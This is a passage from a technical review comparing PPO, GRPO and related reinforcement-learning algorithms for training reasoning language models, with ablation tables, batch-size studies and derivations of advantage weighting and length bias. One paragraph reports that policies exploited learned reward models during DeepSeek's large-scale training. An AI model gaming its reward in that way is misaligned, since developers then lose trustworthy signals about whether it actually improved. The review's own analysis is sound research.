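These numbers show that GRPO can improve a model that is already strong, but not that it beats PPO, because the paper contains no PPO run. Its results table lists other teams' models trained with PPO, including Math-Shepherd-Mistral 7B, which scored 33.0% on MATH. But DeepSeek's model scored 46.8% before any reinforcement learning, so we can't use the difference to compare the algorithms. The paper argues against PPO because of the memory and compute it needs and the difficulty of training a critic. DeepSeek published a direct test only with R1, where PPO came close to GRPO once PPO's λ was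 set to 1.

Using a 1.3-billion-parameter model, Shao's team compared GRPO with rejection sampling, which fine-tunes the policy only on correct solutions. Rejection sampling worked much better when the solutions came from the current policy than when they all came from the starting model, and GRPO did better still. This agrees with Ahmadian's comparison of RLOO and RAFT, in which learning from bad responses also helped. Neither comparison isolated the effect of dividing by the standard deviation or clipping the ratios, and DeepSeekMath doesn't compare GRPO with RLOO or plain REINFORCE.

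The team also sampled several solutions to each problem before and after GRPO. The most common answer was correct more often after GRPO, but the share of problems with at least one correct solution among the samples did not rise. They concluded that the training had made the model more likely to give correct answers it could already produce, rather than improving its fundamental abilities.

### Right-or-wrong rewards in DeepSeek-R1

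DeepSeek then used GRPO on a much larger scale, with a simpler reward. DeepSeek-R1-Zero started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters, and skipped supervised fine-tuning. A program gave a maths response a reward of 1 if its final answer matched the reference answer and 0 otherwise. For code, the program ran tests. A second reward, with equal weight, depended on whether the model had put its reasoning between the required tags. The maths questions for R1 excluded proofs because they are hard to check automatically.

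Each training step used 16 responses to each of 32 questions. Over 10,400 steps, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its reasoning grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. GRPO doesn't use a critic, which would have to predict the outcome of a response before it was finished. *DeepSeek-R1* argues that this is particularly hard with long reasoning, because the model often revises or contradicts what it wrote earlier.

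Correct-or-incorrect rewards suit group comparison because the group's mean is the share of correct answers, which estimates the policy's chance of solving the problem. A perfect critic would predict that chance at the start of the response. Once all the responses in a group use the right tags, the reward for using them cancels out because it raises the mean and each score by the same amount.

An exact checker also keeps GRPO's whitening from amplifying noise in the rewards. If a reward model gives four equally good responses scores of 2.01, 2.00, 1.99 and 2.00, whitening turns them into advantages of 1.41, 0, −1.41 and 0. A program that checks answers would give all four the same score, so their advantages would be zero.

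With scores of 1 and 0, the number of correct responses determines every advantage. The table shows this for groups of 16.

| Correct responses | Advantage if correct | Advantage if incorrect | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 3.87 | −0.26 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 1.73 | −0.58 | 0.43 |
| 8 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |
| 15 | 0.26 | −3.87 | 0.24 |
| 16 | 0 | – | 0 |

A rare success on a hard problem gets a large weight, and so does a rare failure on an easy one. Bay and Yearick prove that, leaving aside clipping, the KL term and the division by length, the update for a prompt is

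$$g = \sigma\,(\bar s_+ - \bar s_-),$$

where $\bar s_+$ and $\bar s_-$ are the average gradients of the log-probability of the correct and incorrect responses. The update therefore moves the policy from the incorrect responses towards the correct ones, and it is strongest when the group splits evenly. If all the responses are correct or all are wrong, the policy learns nothing from the reward. This can waste a lot of computation. For a set of 215,608 maths problems with measured success rates, Bay and Yearick calculate that 44% of groups of eight would be unanimous.

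R1-Zero generated 8,192 responses at a time and trained on them for 16 steps, so most steps used responses from a slightly older version of the policy, unlike in DeepSeekMath. Its successor, R1, also trained on written examples. For R1's first reinforcement learning stage, the team set the clipping limit ε to 10 instead of PPO's usual 0.2. The probability ratio can then rise to 11 before clipping applies. The lower limit is −9, but the ratio is never negative, so clipping never applies to responses with negative advantages. The team said that a low ε cut off the gradients of too many tokens, while a high one risked instability. They also replaced the reference model with the current policy every 400 steps, which let the model move far from its starting point.

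The team avoided learned reward models for reasoning because policies had exploited them in large-scale training. R1's second reinforcement learning stage did use them for general helpfulness and safety, where no program can check the answer. It used them only in the last 400 of its 1,700 steps because the team had found that training on them for longer could also lead to exploitation.

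## Is a well-tuned PPO still worse than the simpler methods?

PPO usually scores about as well as GRPO when its critic works and λ is suitable. PPO tends to do better when each update uses few responses, and its lead shrinks as batches grow. Some of the largest gaps in earlier papers came from PPO runs with a broken critic or a badly chosen λ.

### What a fair comparison needs

In an ideal comparison, PPO and the simpler method would differ only in how they compute advantages. They would start from the same model, train on the same problems, limit policy updates in the same way, and get similar amounts of tuning. Using identical settings does not guarantee that both are equally well tuned, because a learning rate that suits one method can handicap the other, and PPO has extra settings to tune.

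Both methods should also have equal resources, but an equal number of samples doesn't mean equal compute. *Bringing Value Models Back* (Shan, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) estimates that PPO needs 1.8 times as much computation as GRPO for the same responses if the critic is as large as the policy. With equal compute, GRPO could therefore generate and learn from more responses.

A fair comparison also needs a working critic. Yuan's team raised PPO's AIME score from 5.6% to 41.9%, mainly by repairing the critic and changing λ, so a comparison without those changes mostly measures the effect of a known fault. Finally, well-run methods often differ by only a point or two, and the choice of random seed alone can produce a difference that small.

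Few published comparisons meet all of these conditions. In Ahmadian's comparison, for example, RLOO, a method related to GRPO, beat PPO by 32 points, but the PPO model's answers had shrunk to about a dozen words.

### DeepSeek's test

DeepSeek compared PPO with GRPO on MATH in an appendix to the R1 paper. It used DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 2.4 billion of its 16 billion parameters for each token. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at λ = 0.95, the default in most open-source PPO code, but nearly matched it at λ = 1.

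This is strong evidence that a default setting can decide the result. It is weaker evidence about which method is better, because the appendix covers only one model and one task and reports no repeated runs. The appendix also reports no results for values between 0.95 and 1, although Yuan's team got their best score at 0.99.

DeepSeek's researchers concluded that PPO can perform about as well as GRPO when tuned. They still preferred GRPO, mainly because tuning PPO takes extra computation and its critic takes extra memory.

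### Open-Reasoner-Zero and Logic-RL

Other teams got good results from PPO on the same kind of problem. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (2025) used PPO with λ = 1, simple rule-based rewards and no KL penalty. Its 32-billion-parameter model started from the same base model as DeepSeek-R1-Zero-Qwen-32B, which DeepSeek had trained with GRPO. After a tenth as many training steps, the PPO model scored higher than DeepSeek's on AIME 2024, on 500 problems from MATH and on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

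Two teams trained these models with different data and code, so the algorithm may not explain the difference. The number of steps is also a poor measure of efficiency, because a step can contain any number of responses. The result still shows that ordinary PPO can train a strong reasoning model without the more elaborate fixes to the critic, as long as λ is 1.

GRPO is not always the best of the simpler methods, so a PPO run that beats it has not necessarily beaten every method without a critic. *Logic-RL* (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 5,000 logic puzzles, mainly with a modified REINFORCE++, which outperformed GRPO in its experiments. Neither method has a critic, and the modified version borrowed GRPO's practice of putting the KL term in the loss. The difference may therefore come from reward normalisation, which REINFORCE++ does across the whole batch and GRPO does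 within each group.

### What produced VAPO's gain

PPO's clearest win on competition maths came from ByteDance's *VAPO* (Yue, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), which built on VC-PPO's repairs to the critic. Qwen2.5-32B trained with VAPO averaged 60% accuracy over 32 attempts at AIME 2024. The published scores for the same base model trained without a critic were 47% for DeepSeek's GRPO run and 50% for DAPO, a refined version of GRPO. VAPO reached DAPO's score in 40% fewer steps, and three repeated runs all peaked at 60% or 61%.

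VAPO adds seven techniques to plain PPO, and its team removed them one at a time. Plain PPO scored only 5%, after its response length collapsed as it had in Yuan's experiments.

| Technique removed | What the technique does | Score without it |
|---|---|---|
| Critic pre-training | Trains the critic before the policy starts to change | 11% |
| Separate λ values | Uses λ = 1 for the critic and a lower λ for the policy | 33% |
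| Length-based λ | Raises the policy's λ for longer responses | 45% |
| Higher upper clipping limit | Lets the importance ratio rise to 1.28 instead of 1.2 | 46% |
| Token-level loss | Counts every token in the batch equally, so long responses weigh more | 53% |
| Imitation of correct responses | Adds a term that directly raises their probability | 54% |
| Group sampling | Samples 16 responses to each of 512 problems, instead of one to each of 8,192 | 55% |

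Removing any one of the three repairs to the critic or its λ lowered the score by at least 15 points. Each of those runs still had a critic, though a worse one, so the drops measure the harm from a bad critic rather than the benefit of a good critic over none. The drops also sum to 123 points, while the total improvement over plain PPO was 55, so the techniques depend on one another.

DAPO already uses group sampling, the higher clipping limit and the token-level loss, so a better estimate of the critic's contribution is the gap between DAPO's 50% and the 54% that VAPO scored without the imitation term. The two methods still differ in other ways. For example, DAPO replaces groups whose responses all get the same reward. The four-point gap is about one more problem solved per attempt at the 30-problem test. By this estimate, the critic accounts for less than half of VAPO's ten-point lead.

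### PPO and GRPO at different batch sizes

Each of these comparisons used a single batch size, although *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* had found that batch size strongly affects PPO's results. In *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) tested a wide range of batch sizes. They did more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models.

| | Simulated control | Maths | Terminal tasks |
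|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Small network | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen3.5-4B |
| Maximum length | 5, 25 or 200 actions | 4,096 tokens | 65,536 tokens over 64 turns |
| Responses (or episodes) per update | 4 to 65,536 | 4 to 4,096 | 128 to 2,048 |
| Policy updates | 5,000 | 800 | 200 |
| Random seeds | 5 | 3 | 1 |

In the control tasks, the policy swings up a pendulum or makes a simulated cheetah run. In the terminal tasks, a language model types commands into an isolated computer, and hidden tests check whether the model has completed the job. Every task gives a single reward at the end.

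PPO and GRPO maximised the same policy objective with the same policy learning rate, so they differed mainly in how they computed the advantage. For language models, this objective ignores any token whose importance ratio is outside the range 0.5 to 5. GRPO sampled up to 16 responses per problem and PPO sampled one, but the total number of responses per update was equal.

PPO used a pre-trained critic, with λ = 1 for the critic's targets and VAPO's length-based λ for the policy, with up to three values of the setting α. In a long response, the final reward's weight in the first token's advantage is about 0.005% at α = 0.1, 14% at α = 0.5 and 51% at α = 1.5. A low α therefore makes the policy depend heavily on the critic's predictions.

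The table gives average test scores for the language models, over five maths tests or two sets of terminal tasks.

| Task | Responses per update | GRPO | PPO, α = 0.1 | PPO, α = 0.5 | PPO, α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 4 | 40.3% | 42.4% | 43.0% | 41.5% |
| Maths | 16 | 43.3% | 44.7% | 45.2% | 44.3% |
| Maths | 64 | 44.9% | 45.9% | 45.7% | 45.8% |
| Maths | 256 | 46.5% | 46.0% | 47.3% | 47.2% |
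| Maths | 1,024 | 48.3% | 46.3% | 48.1% | 47.9% |
| Maths | 4,096 | 48.1% | 46.9% | 48.2% | 48.1% |
| Terminal | 128 | 29.1% | not tested | 33.8% | 32.0% |
| Terminal | 512 | 32.9% | not tested | 37.5% | 38.8% |
| Terminal | 2,048 | 38.9% | not tested | 39.1% | 38.5% |

In maths, the best version of PPO beat GRPO by 2.7 points with four responses per update and by 1.9 with 16. With 1,024 or more responses per update, GRPO tied with the two versions of PPO that rely less on the critic and beat the one that relies on it most. PPO's lead was larger on the terminal tasks, at up to 5.9 points, and lasted until the batch grew to 2,048 responses.

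GRPO struggles with tiny batches partly because it compares responses within groups. With four responses per update, it had two responses to each of two problems. If the policy solves each problem 30% of the time, two responses to the same problem get the same reward 58% of the time. Both pairs tie in about a third of batches, which leaves GRPO no difference in reward to learn from. PPO can still learn from these batches because its critic supplies a baseline for each response.

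The control tasks made it possible to vary the length of the task while changing little else. On the pendulum, GRPO overtook PPO with α = 0.1 at 4 episodes per update when episodes had 5 actions, at 256 when they had 25, and at 65,536 when they had 200. GRPO needed larger batches on the cheetah, which has six controls instead of one. With 200 actions per episode, the two PPO versions that rely less on the critic still led GRPO there at the largest batch. GRPO led or tied at the largest batch in 15 of the 18 control comparisons.

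### How far the batch-size results can be trusted

Wei's study meets more of the conditions for a fair comparison than the earlier studies, but its terminal results come from one training run per setting. The error estimates are based on testing each trained model eight times, so they exclude variation between seeds. PPO's leads of 3 to 6 points are large compared with the seed variation in maths, though seeds may matter more on long tasks.

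The tuning slightly favoured PPO. The team tried two learning rates for PPO's critic and one or two passes over each batch, while GRPO used settings from earlier work. Both methods kept the same policy learning rate at every batch size. Larger batches often allow larger steps, so the scores for batches of 1,024 or more responses may understate what either method can do.

The critic's input also included information hidden from the policy, such as the reference answer to a maths problem or the tests for a terminal task. The critic can still serve as an unbiased baseline, because this information doesn't depend on the token the policy chooses. GRPO can use this information only through the reward.

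To check whether this mattered, the team trained an ordinary critic on the maths problems, using α = 1.5. At the last token, the critic with the answers explained 97% of the variation in rewards, compared with 53% for the ordinary one. Yet the two policies differed by at most 0.3 points on the test average. The critics were about equally accurate near the start of a response, which may be where accuracy matters most, because the policy still has more of the solution to decide. The team did not repeat this check on the terminal tasks.

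### Why larger batches help GRPO more

Larger batches reduce noise but not bias, and Wei and colleagues turned this into a formula. They measured how well an estimated gradient points in the true direction by the cosine of the angle between the two, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relation. For a batch of $B$ responses, its expected value is approximately

$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1+\nu/B}}.$$

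Here $c$ is the cosine that an infinitely large batch would reach, and the noise scale $\nu$ measures how much the gradient varies between responses. Errors in the critic's later predictions lower $c$ when λ is below 1. A good critic lowers $\nu$.

Suppose GRPO has $c = 1$ and $\nu = 4{,}000$, while PPO has $c = 0.9$ and $\nu = 1{,}000$. With 100 responses, the cosine is 0.16 for GRPO and 0.27 for PPO. With 100,000 responses, it is 0.98 for GRPO and 0.90 for PPO. The two cosines are equal at about 11,800 responses. If the critic's errors were smaller and PPO's $c$ were 0.99, they would be equal at nearly 147,000. PPO therefore stays competitive at larger batches when it relies less on the critic's predictions.

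Task length enters through the noise scale. Without a baseline, the gradient from one episode is its reward times a sum of $H$ terms, one for each action:

$$\hat g = R\sum_{t=1}^{H} X_t, \qquad X_t = \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t).$$

Each $X_t$ has mean zero regardless of what came before it, so different terms are uncorrelated and their average squared sizes add up. If no term has an average squared size above $C$ and the reward lies between 0 and 1, the variance is at most $CH$. Doubling the episode length can therefore double the variance, and GRPO would then need a batch up to twice as large to compensate.

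The team checked this account in the control tasks, where they could estimate the true gradient from about two million episodes. Across checkpoints from the cheetah runs, the formula's typical error was 0.003. GRPO's noise scale in those runs rose from 144 with 5 actions to 4,032 with 200. PPO's gradient always had a lower $c$ than GRPO's, and a lower noise scale in 66 of 90 comparisons.

They did not comparably measure the whole trade-off with language models, where Adam also changes the direction of each update. The theory therefore explains the pattern in the language model results but does not predict the batch size at which the methods tie.

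The control tasks also suggest that the critic was useful mainly as a baseline. At every batch size, PPO with λ = 1, which uses the critic only as a baseline, scored within 0.004 (on a scale from 0 to 1) of PPO with α = 1.5, which also uses the critic's later predictions.

### Checking the critic during training

If a critic helps only when it is good enough, a program could check its quality and ignore it when it is poor. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *EVPO*, use explained variance for this check. Suppose λ is 1 and the only reward comes at the end. The final reward $G$ then equals the true value of the current state plus random variation $\epsilon$ from the tokens still to come. The critic's prediction equals the true value plus an error $\delta$:

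$$G = V(s) + \epsilon, \qquad V_\phi(s) = V(s) + \delta.$$

If the two errors are independent, subtracting the critic's prediction from the reward leaves a variance of $\sigma_\epsilon^2 + \sigma_\delta^2$. Subtracting a constant leaves $\sigma_\epsilon^2 + \sigma_V^2$, where $\sigma_V^2$ is the variance of the true values. The explained variance is therefore

$$\text{EV} = 1 - \frac{\sigma_\epsilon^2+\sigma_\delta^2}{\sigma_\epsilon^2+\sigma_V^2} = \frac{\sigma_V^2-\sigma_\delta^2}{\sigma_V^2+\sigma_\epsilon^2}.$$

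The explained variance is positive only when the critic's errors vary less than the true values do. When it is negative, the critic makes the advantages noisier than a constant baseline would.

In the earlier example, the policy solves half its problems 90% of the time and the rest 10% of the time. The true values at the start of a response have a variance of 0.16, and the random variation adds 0.09. A critic whose error has a variance of 0.04 has an explained variance of 0.48. If the error variance is 0.25, the explained variance is −0.36, and the advantages have a variance of 0.34, compared with 0.25 for a constant baseline.

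GRPO's group mean reflects how hard each prompt is, so a critic can beat GRPO only by predicting differences between responses to the same prompt. EVPO therefore computes explained variance separately for each prompt's group of responses. It uses the critic's predictions as the baseline if the explained variance is positive, and the group mean otherwise.

Pan and colleagues compared EVPO with PPO, GRPO and DAPO on four tasks: Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle; FrozenLake, where the model crosses a slippery grid; WebShop, where it must buy a product that fits a description; and competition maths. They used a 3-billion-parameter model for the first three tasks and a 7-billion-parameter model for maths.

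| Best success rate | Sokoban | FrozenLake | WebShop | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 13.9% | 13.3% | 2.5% | 33.2% |
| PPO | 31.4% | 61.1% | 25.2% | 37.3% |
| GRPO | 15.6% | 23.4% | 14.3% | 37.9% |
| DAPO | 16.2% | 20.7% | 12.7% | 38.5% |
| EVPO | 60.4% | 68.4% | 30.3% | 41.6% |

PPO clearly beat GRPO on the three multi-turn tasks, and GRPO was slightly ahead in maths. This fits Wei's finding that critics help more on longer and more complex tasks. However, the team chose the learning rates based on PPO's improvement on a single seed, then mostly kept them for the other methods. GRPO hardly improved on the untrained model in Sokoban, which suggests that those settings did not suit it. The comparison may therefore favour PPO, which is the reverse of the problem in Ahmadian's study.

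The maths result is also uncertain. Each method's score is the highest it reached during training, measured on only 32 problems with 16 attempts at each. EVPO's lead of 3.1 points over DAPO is equivalent to solving one more problem.

Other experiments tested the criterion more directly. In Sokoban, the critic's explained variance stayed near or below zero for about the first 150 training steps, and the policy learned slowly and erratically. Training went faster when the team replaced the critic with the batch mean for the first 50 steps, or trained the critic alone for 200 steps beforehand. Switching at an explained variance of zero worked better than switching at −0.2, −0.1, 0.1 or 0.2.

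Adding random noise to a trained critic in FrozenLake made the policy steadily worse, but training collapsed completely only when the noise had a standard deviation of 10. Rewards were mostly 0 or 1, so a standard deviation of 1 already puts the explained variance far below zero, the point where the critic starts adding noise. Training can therefore survive an explained variance well below zero.

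The paper proves that switching baselines when explained variance crosses zero gives advantages no noisier than the better of the two baselines. Less noisy advantages don't guarantee a better policy, so the proof doesn't establish the paper's claim that EVPO never does worse than either fixed choice. Explained variance ignores any constant error in the critic's predictions, and an estimate of it from a small group of responses can have the wrong sign. The choice of baseline also depends on the sampled rewards, which slightly violates the condition that keeps a baseline unbiased. EVPO doesn't save memory, because it trains the critic even when it uses the other baseline.

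### Critics that reason in text

Another approach is to build a better critic. An ordinary critic makes its prediction in one pass through the network, which Shan and colleagues argue may be too little computation. They cite a theoretical result that, for some constructed problems, the value function is as hard to compute as anything solvable in polynomial time. Under a widely held assumption in complexity theory, a transformer of fixed depth can't compute such a function in one pass, however large it is, but it can if it first writes out intermediate steps. The result does not show that competition maths is one of these problems.

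Their experiments support the idea that making the critic larger doesn't help on its own. They trained ordinary critics with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict the success of a fixed policy, with ten seeds at each size. The error was about the same at every size and varied sharply between seeds.

The paper's alternative, GenAC, uses a language model as the critic. The critic reads the problem and a partial solution, reasons for about 300 tokens, and rates the chance of success as a whole number from 0 to 10. Its prompt also includes the policy's size and recent average reward, because the chance of success depends on which policy will finish the solution. The critic first learns to imitate reasoning written by GPT-5 and then trains with REINFORCE. Its reward is $1-(r-\hat v)^2$, where $r$ is the actual outcome and $\hat v$ is its prediction rescaled to between 0 and 1.

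This critic had a lower error at every size, and larger versions did better. It picked the best of eight possible next segments of a solution 33% of the time, compared with 20% for an ordinary critic and 12.5% for chance. It also generalized better to unfamiliar problems. Its squared error was 20% lower than the ordinary critic's on problems like those in its training data and 49% lower on science questions.

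The improvement in the policy was much smaller. The team trained Qwen3-8B-Base for 200 steps, with 1,024 responses per step.

| Method | Training runs | Average on six maths tests | Total computation relative to GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 3 | 50.0% | 1 |
| RLOO | 1 | 49.9% | not reported |
| VC-PPO | 3 | 50.9% | 2.1 |
| GenAC | 1 | 51.9% | 4.5 |

GenAC's single run scored 0.7 points above the best VC-PPO run. Most of its lead came from AIME 2024 and a 40-problem test from the American Mathematics Competitions (AMC), and it scored slightly below VC-PPO's average on three of the other four tests. The team had not tried to minimise GenAC's computation, and they calculate that evaluating fewer points in each response would reduce it. But they did not give GRPO the same amount of computation to generate more responses, so the experiment doesn't show that a better critic is the best use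 of that computation.

VC-PPO led GRPO by 0.9 points here, far less than in Yuan's AIME results. This may be because Shan's settings list λ = 1 for both the policy and the critic, a combination that scored below GRPO in Yuan's experiments. The comparison may therefore understate how well VC-PPO can perform.

### The case against a critic

Even with these repairs, no single λ works everywhere. In VAPO's formula for λ, Yue and colleagues used α = 0.05, Qi's team preferred 0.4, and Wei's team got their best results with 0.5 and 1.5. In Wei's maths experiments with 1,024 responses per update, changing α from 0.1 to 0.5 raised PPO's score by 1.8 points but still left it 0.2 points below GRPO. A developer who chooses α badly can therefore lose more than a good critic would have gained. GRPO has its own settings, but none that depends on how far to trust a second network.

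With large batches, the critic's benefit also doesn't justify the extra computation. On Wei's terminal tasks with 2,048 responses per update, GRPO matched both versions of PPO with 18% to 29% less computation. In maths, GRPO with 1,024 responses per update had the highest average score of any run and used less computation than every run with a larger batch.

PPO can be more economical than GRPO when generating responses takes a lot of time or money. With 128 responses per update, PPO scored 33.8% on the terminal tasks after an estimated 91 hours of GPU time. GRPO needed 512 responses per update and 342 hours to reach 32.9%. The PPO estimate leaves out about 50 hours of critic pre-training, which several runs shared, but PPO would still use far less time with all of it included. Generating text took about 80% of GRPO's GPU time on these tasks, and the isolated computers added further costs.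 If each attempt requires many commands or paid services, a critic that reduces the number of attempts can save more time or money than it uses.

Large training runs do not always use batches big enough to remove PPO's advantage. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, for example, used 512 responses per update. At that batch size, PPO led GRPO by about 5 points on the terminal tasks. On Wei's maths problems, the two methods were nearly level at the neighbouring batch sizes of 256 and 1,024.

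## Are the simpler methods themselves stable?

GRPO and its relatives avoid the worst failures of PPO's critic, but they can still collapse. They have no critic to initialise, no critic λ to choose and no critic errors to bias the policy. However, comparing responses within a group introduces two problems. Some groups give the policy nothing to learn from, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes how much each prompt counts. Removing the critic also doesn't prevent other failures that affect PPO, such as runaway response length, loss of variety and small numerical differences between programs.

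### Hard and easy prompts get extra weight

Suppose one of eight responses to a hard problem is correct. GRPO gives that response an advantage of 2.65, and RLOO gives it 1. If four of the eight are correct, each correct response gets 1 from GRPO and 0.57 from RLOO. GRPO's advantage is 2.65 times RLOO's on the hard problem but only 1.75 times on the evenly split one, so no single change to the learning rate would make the two methods match. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) calls this a difficulty bias, which favours very easy problems as well as very hard ones.

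Bay and Yearick show that the division changes what training maximises. Let $p$ be the policy's chance of solving a problem. With large groups, RLOO maximises the average of $p$, while GRPO maximises the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt p$, whose slope is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Under GRPO's objective, raising a problem's success rate from 5% to 10% counts for nearly twice as much as raising another's from 50% to 55%. Solving every problem would maximise both objectives, but they prioritise problems differently during training. On the 215,608 maths problems they analysed, problems with success rates below 10% or above 90% account for 24.7% of the total update with the division, compared with 13.9% without it. The shift is smaller with groups of eight, because such problems often produce groups with identical scores.

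Extra weight on hard problems may even help. Bay and Yearick simulated 6,000 problems, each with a single adjustable parameter in place of a language model. GRPO raised the average success rate on the hardest quarter to 99%, compared with 88% without the division. However, dropping the division also makes every update at most half as large, which may explain part of the gap.

The choice seems to matter little in a real language model. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on maths problems in three ways, dividing by the standard deviation of each group, dividing by that of the whole batch, and not dividing. All three performed about equally well.

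### Long wrong answers are cheap per token

GRPO's original loss divides by the length of each response, so it penalizes each token of a 10,000-token wrong answer one hundredth as much as each token of a 100-token wrong answer with the same advantage. It also reinforces each token of a correct response more when the response is short. This biases the policy toward short correct responses and long incorrect ones.

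Liu and colleagues proposed Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO Done Right", which drops the division by the standard deviation and divides every response's loss by the same constant, such as the maximum length. They compared it with GRPO on Qwen2.5-1.5B, using problems from MATH. With both methods, responses grew longer as the reward rose. After the reward began to level off, they kept growing only with GRPO. Dr. GRPO's wrong answers on the test problems were also much shorter, and its accuracy was similar. The experiment changed both divisions at once, but the length division more likely caused the extra growth, since the standard deviation is the same for every response in a group.

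This result complicates a popular reading of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's ever longer responses. Some of their growth may reflect the loss function rather than better reasoning.

The length bias predates GRPO. Liu's team found that all five open-source PPO implementations they examined, including those in TRL, OpenRLHF and verl, divided the loss by response length, although PPO's objective does not include this step. They suspect that programmers carried this over from pretraining, where the division is harmless because every text in a batch has the same length.

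Without the division by response length, a 10,000-token response contributes a hundred times as many equally weighted terms as a 100-token one, so a few long responses can dominate an update. Khatri's team compared averaging within each response, over all the tokens written for one prompt, and over all the tokens in the batch. Averaging over each prompt's tokens worked best.

### Groups with nothing to compare

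GRPO learns nothing from a group whose responses all get the same score. If the policy solves a problem with probability $p$, this happens to a group of $G$ responses with probability

$$p^G + (1-p)^G.$$

With groups of eight, that is under 1% for a problem the policy solves half the time, but 66% for one it solves 5% of the time. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to their maths problems, using Llama-3.1-8B's success rates over 64 attempts.

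| Responses per group | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups with no gradient | 59% | 44% | 32% | 23% | 17% |

Larger groups help, but with diminishing returns, since the model solved 11% of the problems either every time or never. To get 95% of the average update that a very large group would give, a problem with a 50% success rate needs 11 responses, while one with a 5% success rate needs 69. A fixed group size therefore wastes responses on some problems and is too small for others.

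The problem gets worse as the policy improves, because more groups become entirely correct. Fewer prompts then contribute to each update, and the gradient becomes noisier even with the same settings. A good critic avoids this because if it predicts a 90% chance of success and all the responses succeed, each still has an advantage of +0.1.

*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, introduced a fix called dynamic sampling, which keeps generating groups until it has a full batch of mixed ones and discards the rest. In Bay and Yearick's simulation, this required 3.5 times as many groups. In the DAPO team's runs, the policy still reached a given accuracy sooner with dynamic sampling. The team note that the longest responses usually determine how long a round of generation takes, so extra prompts need not add much time.

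### Loss of variety

The DAPO team also saw the policy's entropy fall quickly in early runs with both PPO and GRPO, and some groups contained nearly identical responses. A policy with such low entropy stops trying new approaches. Its similar responses also tend to get the same score, so still more groups provide no gradient.

The DAPO paper attributes much of this to PPO's upper clipping limit of 1.2. A token with a probability of 0.9 can rise to certainty without reaching the limit, but a token with a probability of 0.01 reaches it at 0.012. The limit therefore restricts unlikely tokens more than likely ones. DAPO raises it to 1.28. If clipping held exactly, a token would then need at least 16 batches to go from 1% to 50%, compared with 22 under the old limit. DAPO keeps the lower limit at 0.8, because widening it would let training push the probabilities of rare tokens towards zero.

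Plain GRPO scored a response as a failure if it reached the length limit before finishing, even when the reasoning so far was sound. DAPO first left these responses out of the loss, then added a penalty that grows steadily from 0 at 16,384 tokens to −1 at 20,480. It also gives every token in a group the same weight, which removes the length bias within the group.

The team added the changes one at a time to a GRPO run on Qwen2.5-32B and measured average accuracy over 32 attempts at AIME 2024.

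| Configuration | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30% |
| Unfinished responses left out | 36% |
| Upper clipping limit raised | 38% |
| Gradual penalty for length added | 41% |
| Equal weight for every token | 42% |
| Dynamic sampling added | 50% |

Each gain depends on the changes already in place, so adding them in another order could give different numbers. The test has only 30 problems, so a gain of one or two points means less than one extra problem solved per attempt. The two largest gains, 6 and 8 points, came from decisions about which responses to train on, not from changes to how GRPO scores or clips them.

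The DAPO team's starting score with plain GRPO was only 30%, while DeepSeek's own run on the same base model had reached 47%. The team concluded that DeepSeek's paper might have left out critical details, a complaint researchers used to make about PPO.

### Noisy importance ratios

GRPO usually makes several updates on each batch, 16 in DAPO's case, and uses importance ratios to correct for text generated by a slightly older version of the model. These ratios add noise. *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025), from Alibaba's Qwen group, reports that the noise builds up over long responses and can make a large model collapse. The group often could not rescue such a run by going back to an earlier checkpoint and retuning the clipping limits.

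The problem is worst in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many small subnetworks, called experts. In Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, about 10% of the experts chosen for the same response changed after a single update. When a token goes through different experts, its probability can change sharply, and its ratio changes too. The Qwen team's earlier remedy, Routing Replay, recorded which experts the old policy had used and forced the new policy to use them when computing the ratios. GRPO needed Routing Replay to train these models properly, but Routing Replay took extra memory and communication.

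Their replacement, GSPO, computes one ratio for the whole response:

$$s = \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/T},$$

which is the geometric mean of the token ratios. Suppose one token in a 1,000-token response has become three times as likely and the rest have not changed. If the response was wrong, GRPO triples that token's gradient, since clipping does not apply in this direction. GSPO's ratio for the response is only 1.0011. The clipping limits have to be correspondingly tight, and the Qwen team used 0.9997 and 1.0004. If the response was correct, this one token is enough to exclude all 1,000 from the update.

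GSPO trained stably without Routing Replay. With the same amount of computation, it scored higher than GRPO on maths and programming, even though it clipped about a hundred times as large a share of tokens. Its developers take this as evidence that GRPO's token-level gradients are mostly noise.

*Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) later trained Qwen3-30B-A3B with a version of GSPO that kept the response-level clipping but dropped the ratio as a weight. The learning curves mostly overlapped with those of standard GSPO. This makes sense because GSPO's clipping limits are so tight that an unclipped response usually has a weight within a few hundredths of a percent of 1. A simpler explanation is that GSPO probably helps by discarding responses that the policy has moved too far on, and by no longer multiplying gradients by noisy token ratios.

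*Orchestrating Tokens and Sequences* (2026) argues that GSPO blurs the credit given to individual tokens and that its tight limits can slow learning. The blurring matters less when every token already has the same advantage than it would with a critic or step-by-step rewards.

The Chinese company MiniMax took a different approach in *MiniMax-M1* (2025). Its method, CISPO, keeps the gradient of a token that PPO would clip and caps only the weight:

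$$L_{\text{CISPO}} = \text{sg}\big[\min(\rho_t, c)\big]\,A_t\,\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t).$$

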